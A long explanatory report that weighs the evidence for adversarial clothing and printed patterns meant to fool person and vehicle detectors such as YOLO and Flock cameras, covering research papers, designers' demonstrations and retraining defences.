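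The order in which detectors are used in training may matter. Li and colleagues made slow progress when they computed a pattern against Faster R-CNN and YOLOv3 together from the start. They instead trained for 300 rounds on Faster R-CNN alone and then 20 on both, which strengthened the attack on five of six other detectors. When Wu and colleagues took their finished YOLOv2 pattern and continued training it on Faster R-CNN alone, it became weaker on every detector in their main comparison, including the Faster R-CNN they had just used. Training on several detectors can clearly help, but neither study establishes a reliable method. In his noRecognition project, Bill Swearingen extends the idea by searching for one pattern to use against eleven models.

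### YOLOv8 and YOLOv9 in the VFACamou study

The largest gap between two neighbouring YOLO versions comes from VFACamou, the drone-camouflage study by Yan and colleagues. Its main table has two unlabelled blocks of results. Values repeated in a second table indicate that the patterns in the upper block were computed against Faster R-CNN and those in the lower block against YOLOv8. All the figures are digital ASRs on people rendered in many poses, with a confidence threshold of 0.5 and an IoU limit of 0.1.

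| Pattern | Computed against | Faster R-CNN | YOLOv8 | YOLOv9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 patch method | Faster R-CNN | 2.70% | 47.78% | 0.12% |
| 2019 patch method | YOLOv8 | 2.40% | 28.38% | 0.14% |
| UV-Attack | Faster R-CNN | 43.28% | 36.96% | 5.08% |
| UV-Attack | YOLOv8 | 52.00% | 58.36% | 21.90% |
| VFACamou | Faster R-CNN | 93.02% | 66.10% | 56.34% |
| VFACamou | YOLOv8 | 53.74% | 66.86% | 13.64% |

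The 2019 method's pattern scored 47.78% on YOLOv8 but only 2.70% on Faster R-CNN, the detector it was designed to fool. The version optimised against YOLOv8 scored lower on YOLOv8, at 28.38%. The 47.78% may therefore reflect something other than successful transfer, such as a tendency of YOLOv8 to miss people in busy prints. A random print would have tested this, but the table has no control garment.

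The other patterns' scores give a rough idea of how often each detector misses people in plain clothes. The weakest pattern on YOLOv8, a version of the 2023 camouflage, scored 11.36%. If no pattern made people easier to detect, YOLOv8 would have missed at most about 11% of people in plain clothes. By the same reasoning, YOLOv9 would have missed at most about 0.1%, so nearly all of VFACamou's 56.34% on YOLOv9 would be due to the pattern.

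That success depended heavily on the detector used to compute the pattern. When YOLOv8 replaced Faster R-CNN, VFACamou's score on YOLOv9 fell from 56.34% to 13.64%. UV-Attack, however, did better with YOLOv8. A closely related version is therefore not always the best substitute for an unknown target detector.

It is also unclear why YOLOv9 resisted so much better than YOLOv8. Both produce the same kind of score and remove duplicate boxes in the same way, so neither feature explains the gap. The training recipe or the model size might explain it, but Yan and colleagues do not give the model sizes. If they compared a small YOLOv8 with a large YOLOv9, the gap may have had little to do with the version.

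*Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models*, which has the same first author, reports a much stronger result for the 2019 method, whose patch lowered YOLOv9's mean average precision from 100% to 15.78%. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because the 15.78% is probably for a patch computed against YOLOv9 itself, while the 0.12% is for a pattern transferred from Faster R-CNN. One study also pasted patches onto photographs, while the other covered rendered clothes with repeated copies. The metrics differ too, since false boxes lower average precision but don't affect ASR.

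### What happens when rivals rerun a method

UV-Attack is the best case for comparing a team's own result with a rival's. Li and colleagues and Yan and colleagues both took human figures from the same public dataset of human movement, varied the poses, and applied the same confidence and IoU thresholds. The following ASRs are for Faster R-CNN, which was also used to compute the patterns.

| Pattern | Test by Li and colleagues | Test by Yan and colleagues |
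|---|---|---|
| 2019 patch method | 16.2% | 2.7% |
| Repeating print (2022) | 6.8% | 12.1% |
| Camouflage (2023) | 25.5% | 3.6% |
| UV-Attack | 85.8% | 43.3% |
| VFACamou | not tested | 93.0% |

UV-Attack's score halved in the rival team's test, and each team's method came first in its own test. Both tests used the same thresholds and the same target, so neither can explain these results. A harder test could explain part of them, but it should also have lowered the repeating print's score, and that score nearly doubled.

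The size of the people in the images is one likely cause. Yan and colleagues designed VFACamou for drones, so they computed the pattern on people shown at several small sizes. Without that step, VFACamou's own score fell from 93.0% to 59.0%. UV-Attack may have scored lower partly because it lacked that step too. That would still leave a gap of about 16 points, which could come from a better VFACamou pattern or from less careful tuning of UV-Attack. The published results aren't enough to tell which. Testing both teams' finished patterns on both sets of images would do much to settle the question.

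A careful rerun can still produce low scores. When Li and colleagues kept the pose fixed, the adversarial T-shirt scored 61.0% on Faster R-CNN, matching the 61% that Xu and colleagues reported for their own digital test. The two tests used different thresholds, so the exact match is partly luck. The T-shirt's score fell to 11.3% when the poses varied. Since the method had worked in the fixed pose, the varied poses are a more plausible cause of the drop than a faulty reproduction.

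How a team lays another team's pattern on the garment can matter even more. In the test by Wang and colleagues, the 2022 print scored 96.9% on YOLOv5 when copies of it were repeated over the whole outfit, but only 39.1% when it covered a limited area. The 2019 patch scored 62.1% and 12.6%, respectively. The 96.9% is the fairer figure for the 2022 print because that print was meant to cover clothing in repeated copies.

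In *PADetBench*, Lian, Pan and colleagues (2024) tested 23 published attacks on people, vehicles and traffic signs in a driving simulator, keeping the weather, distance and camera angle the same for each pattern. The team had no pattern of its own in the comparison to favour. They ran most of the attacks against 48 detectors and measured success as the relative fall in recall compared with unaltered figures, so people whom a detector would have missed anyway did not count in a pattern's favour.

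Most of the patterns for hiding people scored below 20%. The 2022 repeating print did best, and the YOLO versions were among the more robust detectors. Detectors that were more accurate on ordinary images were not reliably more resistant to the patterns.

Lian and colleagues suggest that the scores were lower than in the original papers because their detectors were more robust than the original targets and their conditions were more varied. Comparing each pattern's scores on its original target and on newer detectors, in the same simulated scenes, would help separate the two effects.

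## What do designers' own demonstrations show?

Artists and fashion companies also make adversarial clothing, and some of it is on sale. They usually present it with a live demonstration in which the detector's box around the wearer disappears from a screen. Even an honest demonstration may not show how often the box comes back, or whether the detector would also have missed the wearer in an ordinary shirt.

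### Simon Weckert's Digital Camouflage shirt

In 2026 the German artist Simon Weckert released Digital Camouflage, a button-up shirt covered in blurred patches of bright colour. He designed it in response to a trial of AI video surveillance at Kottbusser Tor in Berlin, according to Dezeen's *Simon Weckert creates Digital Camouflage shirt to avoid AI video surveillance*. The 404 Media article *This 'Digital Camouflage' Shirt Confuses AI-Powered Surveillance Cameras* (Koebler, 2026) describes the cameras there as the city's first police-run cameras with object recognition.

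Weckert told Dezeen that he generated a candidate pattern, ran YOLO on it, measured its confidence in detecting a person, adjusted the pattern and repeated the process until the confidence collapsed. Thys and colleagues used much the same loop in 2019. On the project's web page, *Digital Camouflage*, Weckert (2026) adds that he trained the pattern with the open-source system behind *Adversarial Texture for Fooling Person Detectors in the Physical World*, which makes each piece of a repeating print work by itself. That system did well in physical tests on the detectors it targeted, so it is plausible that the shirt works on Weckert's copy of YOLO.

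He does not name the YOLO version. If he computed the pattern against an old version, it may do little against a new one, as Huang and colleagues found with most of the YOLOv2 patterns they tried on newer models.

Weckert also told Dezeen that the shirt works because its saturated colour transitions strongly activate the network's early layers while its overlapping shapes break up the body's outline, and that neither would be enough alone. Testing this theory would take two more shirts, one with the same shapes in grey and one with the same colours in a random arrangement. Neither Dezeen's article nor Weckert's page includes this comparison.

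He does say on his page that results depend on the model, distance, angle and lighting, and that no pattern can defeat every system. The page gives no success rates, so a buyer can't tell how much each factor matters. Cheng and colleagues found that the effect of distance can be very large.

### A shirt held up to the camera

Koebler tried the shirt in front of a camera connected to a large video screen, where the software had drawn a green box around him labeled "PERSON". The box disappeared when he held the shirt in front of himself, came back when he pulled the shirt away, and disappeared again when he put it back. Holding up the shirt almost certainly caused the misses, because the person, place and light stayed the same, and a box that flickered at random would be unlikely to follow the shirt's movements so closely.

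It is less clear that the pattern caused the missed detections. Koebler describes a comparison between the patterned shirt and no shirt, but isolating the pattern's effect would require a plain shirt held up in the same way. Covering the body can lower detection by itself, as Wu and colleagues' plain grey patch did.

A shirt held in front of the body also covers more of the picture than a worn one. If a person stands 2 metres from the camera and holds the shirt half a metre in front of their chest, it appears 2 / 1.5 = 1.33 times as wide and as high as it would at the chest, and takes up about 1.8 times the area. It may also hide the arms and shoulders, which would otherwise help the detector. Holding up a plain shirt of the same size would have taken a few seconds, and if the detector had still drawn a box around the person, covering alone would not explain the result.

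A shirt held by the shoulders also hangs fairly flat, like a poster. Wu and colleagues found that a pattern that works on a poster can fail on a sweatshirt, so Koebler's trial is weak evidence of how well the shirt works when worn.

### Filming at Kottbusser Tor

Weckert also documented the shirt on site at Kottbusser Tor. In the demonstration on his page, the detector marks every passer-by as a person but not the wearer. This is better evidence in one respect, because a worn shirt covers no more of the body than an ordinary one. The boxes around the passers-by also show that the detector was working in that light and at that threshold. But the passers-by were at other distances and angles, so the demonstration doesn't show whether the detector would have found the same wearer in a plain shirt.

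A short clip can't show how often the shirt works, either. If the detector missed the wearer in only 30% of a five-minute recording, there would still be 90 seconds of footage without a bounding box, enough for a convincing video. Weckert does not say how much he filmed or how often the box returned. He also labels four pictures on the page as AI-generated, so they aren't evidence that the shirt works.

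Gizmodo's *Trend Alert* reports repeating the result with a "similar browser-based detection system". The detector drew boxes around people far in the background but not around the man at the front. The writer apparently ran the detector on one of Weckert's pictures instead of wearing the shirt. This is a small test of whether the effect transfers to another detector, though Gizmodo names neither the detector nor the picture, and the detector may have been closely related to Weckert's. The test involved no new wearer, camera or place. If Weckert chose the picture because YOLO missed the wearer in it, other detectors would also be more likely than usual to miss him.

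None of this tests the police system, and Weckert says explicitly that he makes no claim about it. He used a generic copy of YOLO, so his footage shares only its location with the police cameras. Those cameras may hang higher, compress the video more and use another detector or threshold. The police system also has a different task, which Weckert describes as sorting behaviour into "normal" and "suspicious". It might do this by following the position of people's limbs, and a shirt optimised to lower a "person" score may have little effect on that.

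In his main argument, Weckert says that the manufacturer's name is secret and nobody outside can test the police system, while a widely used detector of the same general type fails against a piece of fabric. He asks how much the public should then trust the police system. The complaint about secrecy does not depend on the shirt, since outsiders without access can't check how well the cameras detect people in ordinary clothes either. The comparison with YOLO is weaker because patterns transfer so unevenly between detectors. A miss by YOLO is a reason to ask for a test of the police system, but it hardly predicts the result.

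An independent laboratory could answer Weckert's question without revealing the software. It could test the system in confidence and publish only how often the system missed people in plain and patterned clothes. This would address a possible police objection that open access would help people design patterns against the cameras.

### Cap_able's knitted garments

The Italian company Cap_able, founded by Rachele Didero and Federica Busani, sells adversarial knitwear. *CAPABLE* (Didero and Conti, 2022) describes how the first garments were developed. In jacquard knitting, each stitch acts as a pixel, but an adversarial image usually has many colours and more pixels than a knitting machine can reproduce at a useful size. The team therefore tried different yarns, colours, stitch sizes and pattern sizes, first to find a fabric that worked and then to make garments that still worked when worn.

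The designers tested the garments with YOLO indoors and outdoors, on models who stood still, moved around and talked to each other, and compared the results with those for models in other clothes. They concluded that the lighting and the sheen of the yarn were decisive. The test conditions were more varied than those Weckert describes, but Didero and Conti give neither a success rate nor the number of trials.

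Their main measure of success was also unusual, namely whether the wearer's face stayed outside any box that YOLO drew. By this standard, a "person" box around part of the sweater is a success if it leaves out the face, although it would still set off an intruder alarm. Depending on the pattern, YOLO detected nothing, or it reported people or animals such as dogs, zebras and giraffes. Confidence scores for the animals were between 30% and 99%. A "zebra" box can appear alongside a "person" box, because YOLO software normally removes duplicates only among boxes with the same label.

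Both founders have since given a figure of 60%, but they define it differently. In The Record's *Facial recognition’s latest foe*, Didero says the success rate with YOLO is around 60%, and the article explains success as YOLO identifying, for example, a giraffe but not a human face. This can't be literally right for a standard YOLO trained on COCO, which has a "person" class but no "face" class. Busani told Business Insider that at least 60% of the people who wore the collection in tests registered as animals and not as humans. That is an impressive result if it means 60% of people throughout a video, but if it means 60% of frames, YOLO may have detected every wearer at some point. Neither article gives the detection threshold or the miss rate in ordinary clothes.

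Cone Magazine's *Opacity Is a Right* reports "up to 75 percent orange confidence" from YOLO for a cheaper printed T-shirt from 2025. That figure is the highest score for the wrong label, "orange", and doesn't show how often YOLO also detected the person.

Press reports often describe Cap_able's clothes as protection against face recognition, which is a separate task from person detection. A face recognition system can search the whole image for faces without detecting a person first, although The New York Sun's *The Ugly Sweaters That Make You Invisible to Face Recognition Technology* assumes one that can't. In Biometric Update's *Designers take on facial recognition with adversarial fashion*, NtechLab, a company that sells face recognition, says its software detected every face in Cap_able's own demonstration video. NtechLab has a commercial interest in this result, but it supplied videos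 of the software at work, and the result is unsurprising because the sweaters leave the face uncovered. The New York Sun adds that Cap_able can't test its clothes against proprietary software such as Clearview AI's, another face recognition company.

### Tests by people who don't sell the clothes

The fashion researcher Jennifer Bell has criticised the whole market on these grounds, saying that "none of these products are tried and tested" (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *Adversarial Clothing Designed to Fool Facial Recognition Systems*). Bruce Schneier, a security expert, shares her concern and adds that a software update could cancel a garment's effect even after a successful test. Digital Trends similarly warns that a controlled test on one detector can't prove that a garment will work in public. Albert and colleagues found that the physical testing in widely publicised research papers was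 also too limited to support general claims.

The closest thing to an independent product test is the Mozilla Foundation's *Antisurveillance Fashion Privacy Review*. The reviewer set up an Imou home security camera to send a phone alert whenever it detected a human. She walked past it first without any of the products and then wearing each one. She went undetected in all four products from the brand Yelo Pomelo and all the garments from AntiAI Clothing. The review also covered Cap_able, but gives no separate result for its clothes.

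This test avoids several weaknesses of the designers' demonstrations. The sellers had not chosen the camera, the reviewer wore the clothes herself, and she judged each whole walk by whether the camera sent an alert, which is what matters to its owner. But the review does not mention a walk in a plain garment or say how often she repeated each walk. Many home cameras pause between alerts, so a second walk soon after the first may not trigger one whatever the person is wearing. This is less likely to be the full explanation because the camera did send an alert when she wore reflective glasses designed to defeat face recognition.

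The reviewer then tried software that estimates body pose, using a model trained with Google's Teachable Machine. None of the garments defeated it, although they could evade a detector, which is a different type of model. This is a reason to doubt that success against YOLO would carry over to behaviour analysis at Kottbusser Tor.

A study of face recognition shows that designers can run much more thorough tests. Petrelli, Dulake and colleagues (2026), in *Design-driven Deception of Face Recognition*, began with 120 ideas for avoiding recognition, tried 50 in the laboratory, and developed seven disguises from the 19 that worked. Fourteen people then wore the disguises past cameras in a corridor, in a hall and at an entrance gate. The software performed poorly in the corridor and the hall, where a failure to recognise somebody would have been weak evidence that the disguise worked. The researchers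 ran their larger experiment at the gate, with 39 people of different ethnicities and three recognition models. A similar study of adversarial shirts would need a place where the detector reliably finds people in plain shirts.

### Protest or protection?

Both designers reply that hiding the wearer is only part of the purpose. Weckert writes that his shirt is a visible sign that not everyone consents to being read by machines, rather than a tool for evading the police or a promise of anonymity. In Domus' *A fashion brand wants to make you invisible to AI surveillance systems* (2026), Didero says the goal is "not necessarily to 'block' technology" but to stop people from adopting it uncritically, and that even imperfect resistance can make surveillance visible. Bell also accepts that the clothes can make a public statement without working perfectly.

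This is a good answer to the charge that the clothes fail against some cameras, because a protest shirt can start a conversation about surveillance even if every detector finds its wearer. It is a weaker answer for people who buy the clothes as protection. Didero told Cone Magazine that she imagines people wearing the printed T-shirt at demonstrations, and cited reports that Hungary was using face recognition against participants in Budapest Pride. A protester who believes the shirt hides them could take a risk they would otherwise avoid. Schneier worries about this kind of mistaken reliance.

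## What happened when a pattern was taken to a camera in actual use?

In August 2026 Bill Swearingen, a cybersecurity professional in Kansas City, tried one of his noRecognition project's patterns against a Flock Safety camera, a commercial device that American police forces use to read number plates. Unlike most sellers of adversarial clothing, noRecognition also publishes test scores. *No Recognition* (Wilmore, 2026) traces the project to a protest that Swearingen considered attending, where he worried that cameras might log who took part.

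He wants to keep people out of the searchable records that such cameras produce. Tate (2026) explains in *Anti-Surveillance Tech Is Coming as the Demand for Anti-AI Detection Increases* that somebody would then have to watch the footage to find them.

The published scores for clothing come from simulations, and the live trial used a car. Both are useful evidence, but neither measures how well a person wearing one of the garments evades a real camera.

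### A search that learns from each detection

According to TechSpot, Swearingen began with a small test lab for defeating individual public detectors and later built a reinforcement-learning system to teach a model "how to paint", as Swearingen puts it. In reinforcement learning, a program receives a score for each attempt and becomes more likely to repeat choices that scored well. Here the program generates a pattern and tests it against detection software. If the software still detects the person or object the pattern covers, the program adjusts the pattern and tries again.

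A pattern that fails to hide the wearer may still be worth developing. Suppose the detector's confidence score for the wearer is 0.90 in a plain shirt, 0.85 with one pattern and 0.60 with another. At a detection threshold of 0.25, the detector finds the wearer in all three cases, but the last pattern is a better starting point. Playtech's *Hainele care te fac invizibil în fața camerelor cu recunoaștere facială* describes Swearingen measuring how far each design lowers the detectors' confidence, then improving the designs that work and discarding the others.

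Thys and colleagues needed the detector's weights to compute a gradient, but reinforcement learning can work from the detector's output alone. It usually needs many more trials, because each trial produces only one number, while a gradient gives a direction for every pixel. noRecognition uses both methods on separate groups of computers, according to hamradio.my, an amateur-radio blog.

Fast Company Middle East's *AI security cameras are everywhere. Can these garments scramble them all?* reports a total of 31.7 million digital tests. Swearingen told Wilmore that his home computer would have needed about seven years to run them. A larger machine, obtained through a local startup programme, cut that to three months.

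The program probably tried far fewer than 31.7 million patterns, because each one needs several tests. If it tried each pattern on 20 pictures with each of eleven models, that would take 220 tests, so 31.7 million tests would cover about 144,000 patterns. A large search is more likely to find a strong pattern, but it doesn't make the final score more reliable. That depends on how many new people and scenes the testers use to check the chosen pattern.

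According to *The Camouflage Hoodie* (rawveg, 2026), Swearingen tried shirts printed with text and with dozens of human faces before he settled on dense geometric patterns. Playtech reports that the face-covered shirts worked to some extent, but that few people would want to wear one. The change was therefore partly a matter of taste, and doesn't by itself show that geometric patterns deceive detectors better.

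Most current patterns are repeating tiles because, according to Fast Company Middle East, they survive when the fabric is cut and some of the pattern stays visible whichever part of the garment faces the camera. The designers of the 2022 repeating print used tiles for the second reason too. The size of the tiles on the cloth also matters, which limits how much a manufacturer can scale a pattern to fit a scarf or a hoodie.

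### What the published scores cover

Swearingen tested against ten models in June and eleven by August. According to hamradio.my, only five of the eleven detect people, while four detect faces and two recognise them. The person detectors include small versions of YOLOv5 and YOLOv8, and another YOLOv5 model from a deployed surveillance camera. That model is probably Flock's, since rawveg reports that Swearingen analysed a YOLOv5 model used on Flock cameras.

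The main published scores are 61.7% non-detection on the model from the deployed camera, 90% on the standard YOLOv5, and 86% on face detection. Tate reports that the project labels nearly all its scores as digital, with the printing and camera simulated. Tests with real ink, fabric, lenses and light are planned for a later phase.

The 61.7% is 148 misses in 240 evaluations. If the evaluations were independent, the usual 95% interval would be

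p ± 1.96 √(p(1 − p)/n) = 0.617 ± 0.062

or about 55% to 68%. This would be precise enough for most purposes. But several evaluations probably show the same person from different angles or in different poses, so they are not independent.

Suppose the 240 evaluations were 24 views of each of ten people, with a correlation of 0.5 between views of the same person. By the formula for effective sample size, they would be equivalent to about 19 independent evaluations, and the interval would widen to roughly 40% to 83%. The true interval could be narrower or wider, because hamradio.my does not give the number of people or scenes. Swearingen told Wilmore that he can see some differences in his results between ages, races and body types, which is a reason to expect some correlation.

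The project tests patterns on people whom the program did not use to compute them, so a pattern can't score well only because it suits the few people it was computed on. But the scores are still biased if Swearingen also used the new people to choose the best pattern. Suppose 100 patterns all had a true non-detection rate of 55%, and he scored each on 240 independent evaluations. Chance alone would raise the best score to about 63%, slightly above the published one.

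The figure of 148 out of 240 is also a raw count, with nothing subtracted for the project's black control garment. The subtraction could be especially large for the 86% on face detection if the printed item covers part of the face, as a neck gaiter can, because a plain black one would hide the same features.

The 61.7% figure applies to what hamradio.my calls "full-coverage garment patterns", but the first products are a neck gaiter, a T-shirt and a sweatshirt. A noRecognition T-shirt could lose much of that effect, as Li and colleagues' pattern did when it covered only the torso. Fast Company Middle East also reports that each customer gets a unique pattern, so even a perfect test of one shirt would leave some doubt about how well another works.

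The non-detection rate was 28 points lower on the deployed camera's YOLOv5 than on the standard YOLOv5, so the camera's detector resisted better. Playtech reports Swearingen's view that detectors on cameras are vulnerable because they make compromises to run fast on weak processors, which may still be true. The two scores may also come from different patterns, which would make the detectors harder to compare. In either case, a high score on the public YOLOv5 is a poor estimate of the score on a camera that uses its own YOLOv5.

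### Eleven models beaten, but by different patterns

Jalopnik's *How Camouflage Confuses Flock Cameras And Their Detection Algorithms* reports that the patterns defeated eleven open-source algorithms and concludes that they can fool Flock cameras, Axon body cameras and devices running Clearview AI. TechSpot also writes that the system has produced patterns that can defeat all eleven. A reader could easily conclude from this that one shirt works against all of these systems.

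Tate reports that, according to the project, no single pattern beats all eleven. Swearingen told Fast Company Middle East that he had beaten every model he tested but was still looking for "that one pattern that works across many models at once".

This difference affects how well a shirt works on an ordinary walk. Suppose pattern A hides its wearer from one detector 90% of the time and from a second only 5% of the time, while pattern B does the reverse. Swearingen could truthfully say his patterns had beaten both detectors. But someone wearing pattern A past a camera of each kind would probably be detected by the second. To benefit from both patterns, they would have to change shirts between cameras, and they wouldn't know when to change because detectors on the street aren't labelled.

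"Defeat" also overstates some of these results. The detector from the deployed camera still found the person in 92 of 240 evaluations. A camera usually takes several pictures of a passer-by, so a detector that finds the person in more than a third of them may well register most people who walk past.

The evidence that results on models carry over to products is weaker still. Ten of the eleven models on hamradio.my's list have publicly available designs, such as YOLOv8 and the face recogniser ArcFace. According to Playtech, when Swearingen had no access to a company's equipment, he studied the available information and recreated the equipment's operating conditions in software. A result on such a substitute is a reason to test an Axon camera, but the company may have trained its own version of the model on different images or set a different threshold. The two YOLOv5 scores suggest how much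 such differences can matter.

### The Toyota and the Flock camera

On 7 August 2026, at the Def Con security conference in Las Vegas, Swearingen presented the first public trial of a noRecognition pattern on a real camera. He and Donut Media, an automotive YouTube channel, had covered a 2009 Toyota Yaris with a printed pattern and driven it past a Flock camera. TechSpot quotes him as saying afterwards, "We proved it was effective." Bitdefender reports that the camera recorded the car but its detection software "logged nothing". According to Tate, Swearingen concluded that the pattern worked, though the wheels were a problem.

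Donut Media's video of the test gave a less favourable impression when it came out about three weeks later. Carscoops' *You Can Hide From Flock’s Cameras* describes three stages:

| Covering on the car | Result |
|---|---|
| None | Camera detected a vehicle with over 90% confidence |
| Pattern on the body | Camera still detected the car, at some moments as if the pattern had no effect |
| Pattern on the body and windows | Camera did not trigger |

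These accounts are compatible if Swearingen was describing the last stage. TechSpot had mentioned in August that Donut Media planned to release a video of the trial, so the articles probably concern the same car and tests. The September account gives a better idea of how narrow the success was, because the August reports left out that the car was still detected with its whole body wrapped and that the team then had to cover the windows, which no driver could do on a public road.

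Swearingen told Donut Media that the camera saves no photograph when its confidence is below 75%. If he is right, the pattern only had to lower the score from a little over 90% to just under 75%. A score of 70% would count as a miss on this camera, but a detector using the Ultralytics default threshold of 25% would still draw a box. The camera's threshold therefore favours the pattern. According to Swearingen, it is the setting of a commercial product, so the trial is a fair test of that product but not of other cameras.

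The camera may not work exactly this way. In September, Wired and 404 Media examined data from another Flock camera, which vandals had taken down. Blaze Media's *Vandals got hold of a Flock camera* (2026) summarises their finding that the camera takes roughly 28 to 100 photographs when something moves into view, then scans them and sends the relevant parts to Flock. If so, the detector runs after the photographs are taken and influences which images leave the camera. This fits Bitdefender's description of a car that the camera recorded but did not log. The result for the driver could still be the same, unless somebody later searches the camera itself.

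### Did the pattern cause the miss?

The last stage of the trial added more of the pattern and also hid the windows, which help make a car recognizable. A plain wrap over the same body and windows would have separated these effects. If the camera had also missed a black Yaris with black windows, the pattern would explain little of the result. The project's simulations include this kind of comparison, using a black panel of the same size, but Carscoops mentions no plain wrap in the live trial.

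What the result shows about the camera's miss rate also depends on how many times the car drove past, which Carscoops does not report. If the camera misses the fully wrapped car with probability m on each pass, the chance of n misses in a row is mⁿ. If we treat miss rates as implausible when this chance is below about 5%, the miss rate could be as low as 5% after one unnoticed pass, but it would have to be at least 55% after five in a row and at least 86% after 20. Carscoops uses the word "barely" in its summary of the team's success, which suggests that the result was not overwhelming.

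A camera can also fail for reasons unrelated to the car in front of it. The logs that Wired examined from one camera covered about 21 days and more than 50,000 vehicles. Blaze Media reports that they contained some 27,000 errors from a lack of storage space, along with crashes and restarts. The camera in the trial may have been in better condition, but the easiest safeguard would be to drive an unwrapped car past immediately before and after each wrapped pass. If the camera logged both unwrapped cars and missed the wrapped one, a fault would be an unlikely explanation.

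The trial also had an advantage over a laptop demonstration because the testers used the commercial product, so a printed pattern had to work against its lens, image processing and detector. The testers could apparently read the camera's confidence score too, so they could see the pattern fail on the body alone and then try something else. A driver who passes a police camera gets no such feedback. Access to the score suggests that the testers had some control over the camera, so the trial may have been closer to a physical test on a deployed model than to a field test on a police network.

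### From a car to a shirt

For clothing, the trial is mainly evidence that a commercial camera can miss something it would normally detect when a printed pattern covers enough of it, though the trial did not include a plain wrap for comparison. At the second stage, the pattern covered the whole painted body, but the camera still detected the car, probably with the help of the wheels and windows. Carscoops also mentions the car's heat. By analogy, the head, hands and legs that a shirt leaves visible may be enough for a detector to recognize a person.

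The two cases differ in many ways, and two of those differences make the car easier for the pattern's designer. A car body is rigid, so the wrap keeps its shape from one pass to the next, while Xu and colleagues found that folds cause much of the loss on a T-shirt. The car is also much larger than a torso, so it fills more of the image at the same distance and more of the print's detail is preserved.

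A shirt could also have an advantage, because Flock built the camera to photograph vehicles and its detector may be better at finding cars than pedestrians. The pattern in the trial had to lower a "vehicle" score, while a pattern on clothing has to lower a "person" score. A pattern can do one and fail at the other, so the Yaris result can't be used to estimate how often a hoodie would work.

Testers could run a direct test on the same kind of camera, because the software on the dismantled one also detects people and logs their positions in the image with confidence scores. They could have several volunteers walk past the camera in a noRecognition garment and in a black one of the same cut, then compare the scores. Each complete walk should count as one trial.

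Swearingen told Wilmore in June that he hoped to wear the patterns in front of real cameras and move towards real-world demonstrations by August, but the August demonstration used the car. Neither Fast Company Middle East nor TechSpot describes a trial with a person wearing one of the garments, although the crowdfunding campaign for them opened the same week. The nearest comparison is the Mozilla Foundation's test of other brands, which involved walking past a home security camera.

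People pledged money for the clothes before any such test. Swearingen had asked for $5,000. By 31 August the campaign had raised more than $130,000, according to the Shared Security Podcast's *Could a Pattern on Your Clothing Fool Facial Recognition?*, and by 4 September 1,138 people had pledged $194,103, an average of about $171 each. Some of the money is meant for fabric and cameras, so the backers are partly paying for the physical tests needed to find out whether the clothes work. This is reasonable to support, as long as they don't rely on the clothes in the meantime.

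### Why the strongest patterns stay private

Swearingen keeps his best patterns off the internet so that camera companies can't train their detectors on them. This is a reasonable precaution, since a published image is easy to copy into a training set, but it also prevents outsiders from checking the project's best results. Researchers can test the public patterns, but they would learn little about the private ones from a failure, and they couldn't tell from a success whether the published scores are typical.

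Tate trusts noRecognition more than its competitors because it publishes its failures and describes its tests. That is a good reason to take its scores seriously, but it is no substitute for independent replication. An independent laboratory could repeat the tests confidentially, without revealing the patterns. Confidential testing would also suit the police system that Simon Weckert criticises.

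It is also hard to keep a pattern secret when people wear it in public. A camera company could buy a shirt, or find one in its own footage, because the pattern doesn't stop the camera from recording. If each customer had a separate pattern, a company that obtained one shirt would have only one pattern. But the same program produces all of them, and if they deceive the detector through similar shapes and colours, the company may need only a few examples to make the rest less effective.

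## How are test findings built into a detector?

A camera company that gets hold of an adversarial shirt can film people wearing it and use the footage to retrain its detector. The company studies the frames in which the detector missed the wearer, while garment designers study the rest.

### From missed frames to a retrained detector

The company would go through five steps:

1. It films several people in the adversarial garment and in a control garment, runs the detector, and collects the frames in which the detector missed somebody.
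2. Its staff draw a box by hand around each missed person and label it "person".
3. They add these frames to the detector's original training photographs.
4. They continue the training on the combined set until the detector finds the people in the new frames as well.
5. They test the result on new footage of both ordinary and adversarial clothing.

Developers often save time by having an existing detector propose the labels, but it proposes no box for a wearer it misses. Unless someone adds the box by hand, training treats the wearer as background and teaches the detector to ignore the garment even more reliably.

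If the print always appears on a person in the new frames, the detector may learn that the print itself indicates a person and draw a box around the same shirt on a hanger. Adding photographs of the garment without a wearer should reduce this risk.

The final test has to use footage recorded separately from the training footage. If the company films one shirt for ten minutes, trains on every second frame and tests on the rest, the detector will score very well because neighbouring frames are almost identical. New wearers and places make the test harder, but the company has to test a garment left out of training to find out whether the detector has learned about more than one shirt.

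### Collections of patches and clothes

Photographing and labelling enough examples is slow, so some researchers publish their collections. Braunegg, Chakraborty and colleagues (2019) published *APRICOT*, which they describe as the first public set of photographs of printed adversarial patches in real surroundings. Twenty volunteers took 1,011 pictures of 60 patches with their phones in public places, indoors and outdoors.

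These patches made detectors report objects that weren't there, such as an apple or a suitcase, rather than hiding people. Faster R-CNN drew a false box 77% of the time when the team pasted the patches into photographs, but only 38% of the time in the volunteers' pictures. The collection includes no clothing. It also has no training photographs, because taking enough of them would have cost too much.

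*Segment and Complete* (2021) added exact outlines of the patches to the same photographs, so that developers could test programs that cut patches out of an image. *Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* has a far larger collection, with 94,000 images of 94 kinds of patch, but software pasted in every patch. The paper leaves printed clothing for future work.

*DePatch* (2024) describes a set of pictures of people in adversarial clothes and with adversarial posters, in various postures, at 1.5, 3 and 4.5 metres from the camera. The team made it to compare patterns, not to train detectors. Training a detector on these pictures alone would leave out the small, distant figures that a street camera records.

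### Why one shirt teaches too little

Training changes a detector only as much as is needed to fit the training images. If those images show only one adversarial shirt, the detector can eliminate its errors on them just by learning that shirt's colours and shapes. But a 300 × 300 pixel pattern has 270,000 colour values, so a designer can compute many other patterns that look quite different.

An experiment by Braunegg and colleagues suggests that a detector trained to find adversarial patches can learn only their superficial features. They trained one Faster R-CNN to find adversarial patches pasted onto COCO photographs, and another to find pasted squares and circles of random noise. On the volunteers' pictures, the first had an average precision (AP) of 94.3% and the second 93.6%. Training on random noise worked almost as well as training on real patches, so the detector had probably learned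 to find bright, busy shapes. Its most confident false alarms were mostly colourful, textured objects. On a street, it would presumably flag some ordinary shirts too, and it might miss adversarial camouflage in muted colours.

More varied training examples help, though unevenly. *Revisiting* retrained three defences on its collection and tested them on two clothing patterns that it had left out, pasted into photographs as patches. Two of the defences, SAC (from *Segment and Complete*) and NAPGuard, look for patches and remove them before detection. The third, Ad-YOLO, is a YOLO detector that learns to recognise patches itself.

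| Defence | AP for people, 2019 sweatshirt pattern | AP for people, 2019 T-shirt pattern |
|---|---|---|
| SAC | 4.2% → 71.3% | 34.3% → 64.5% |
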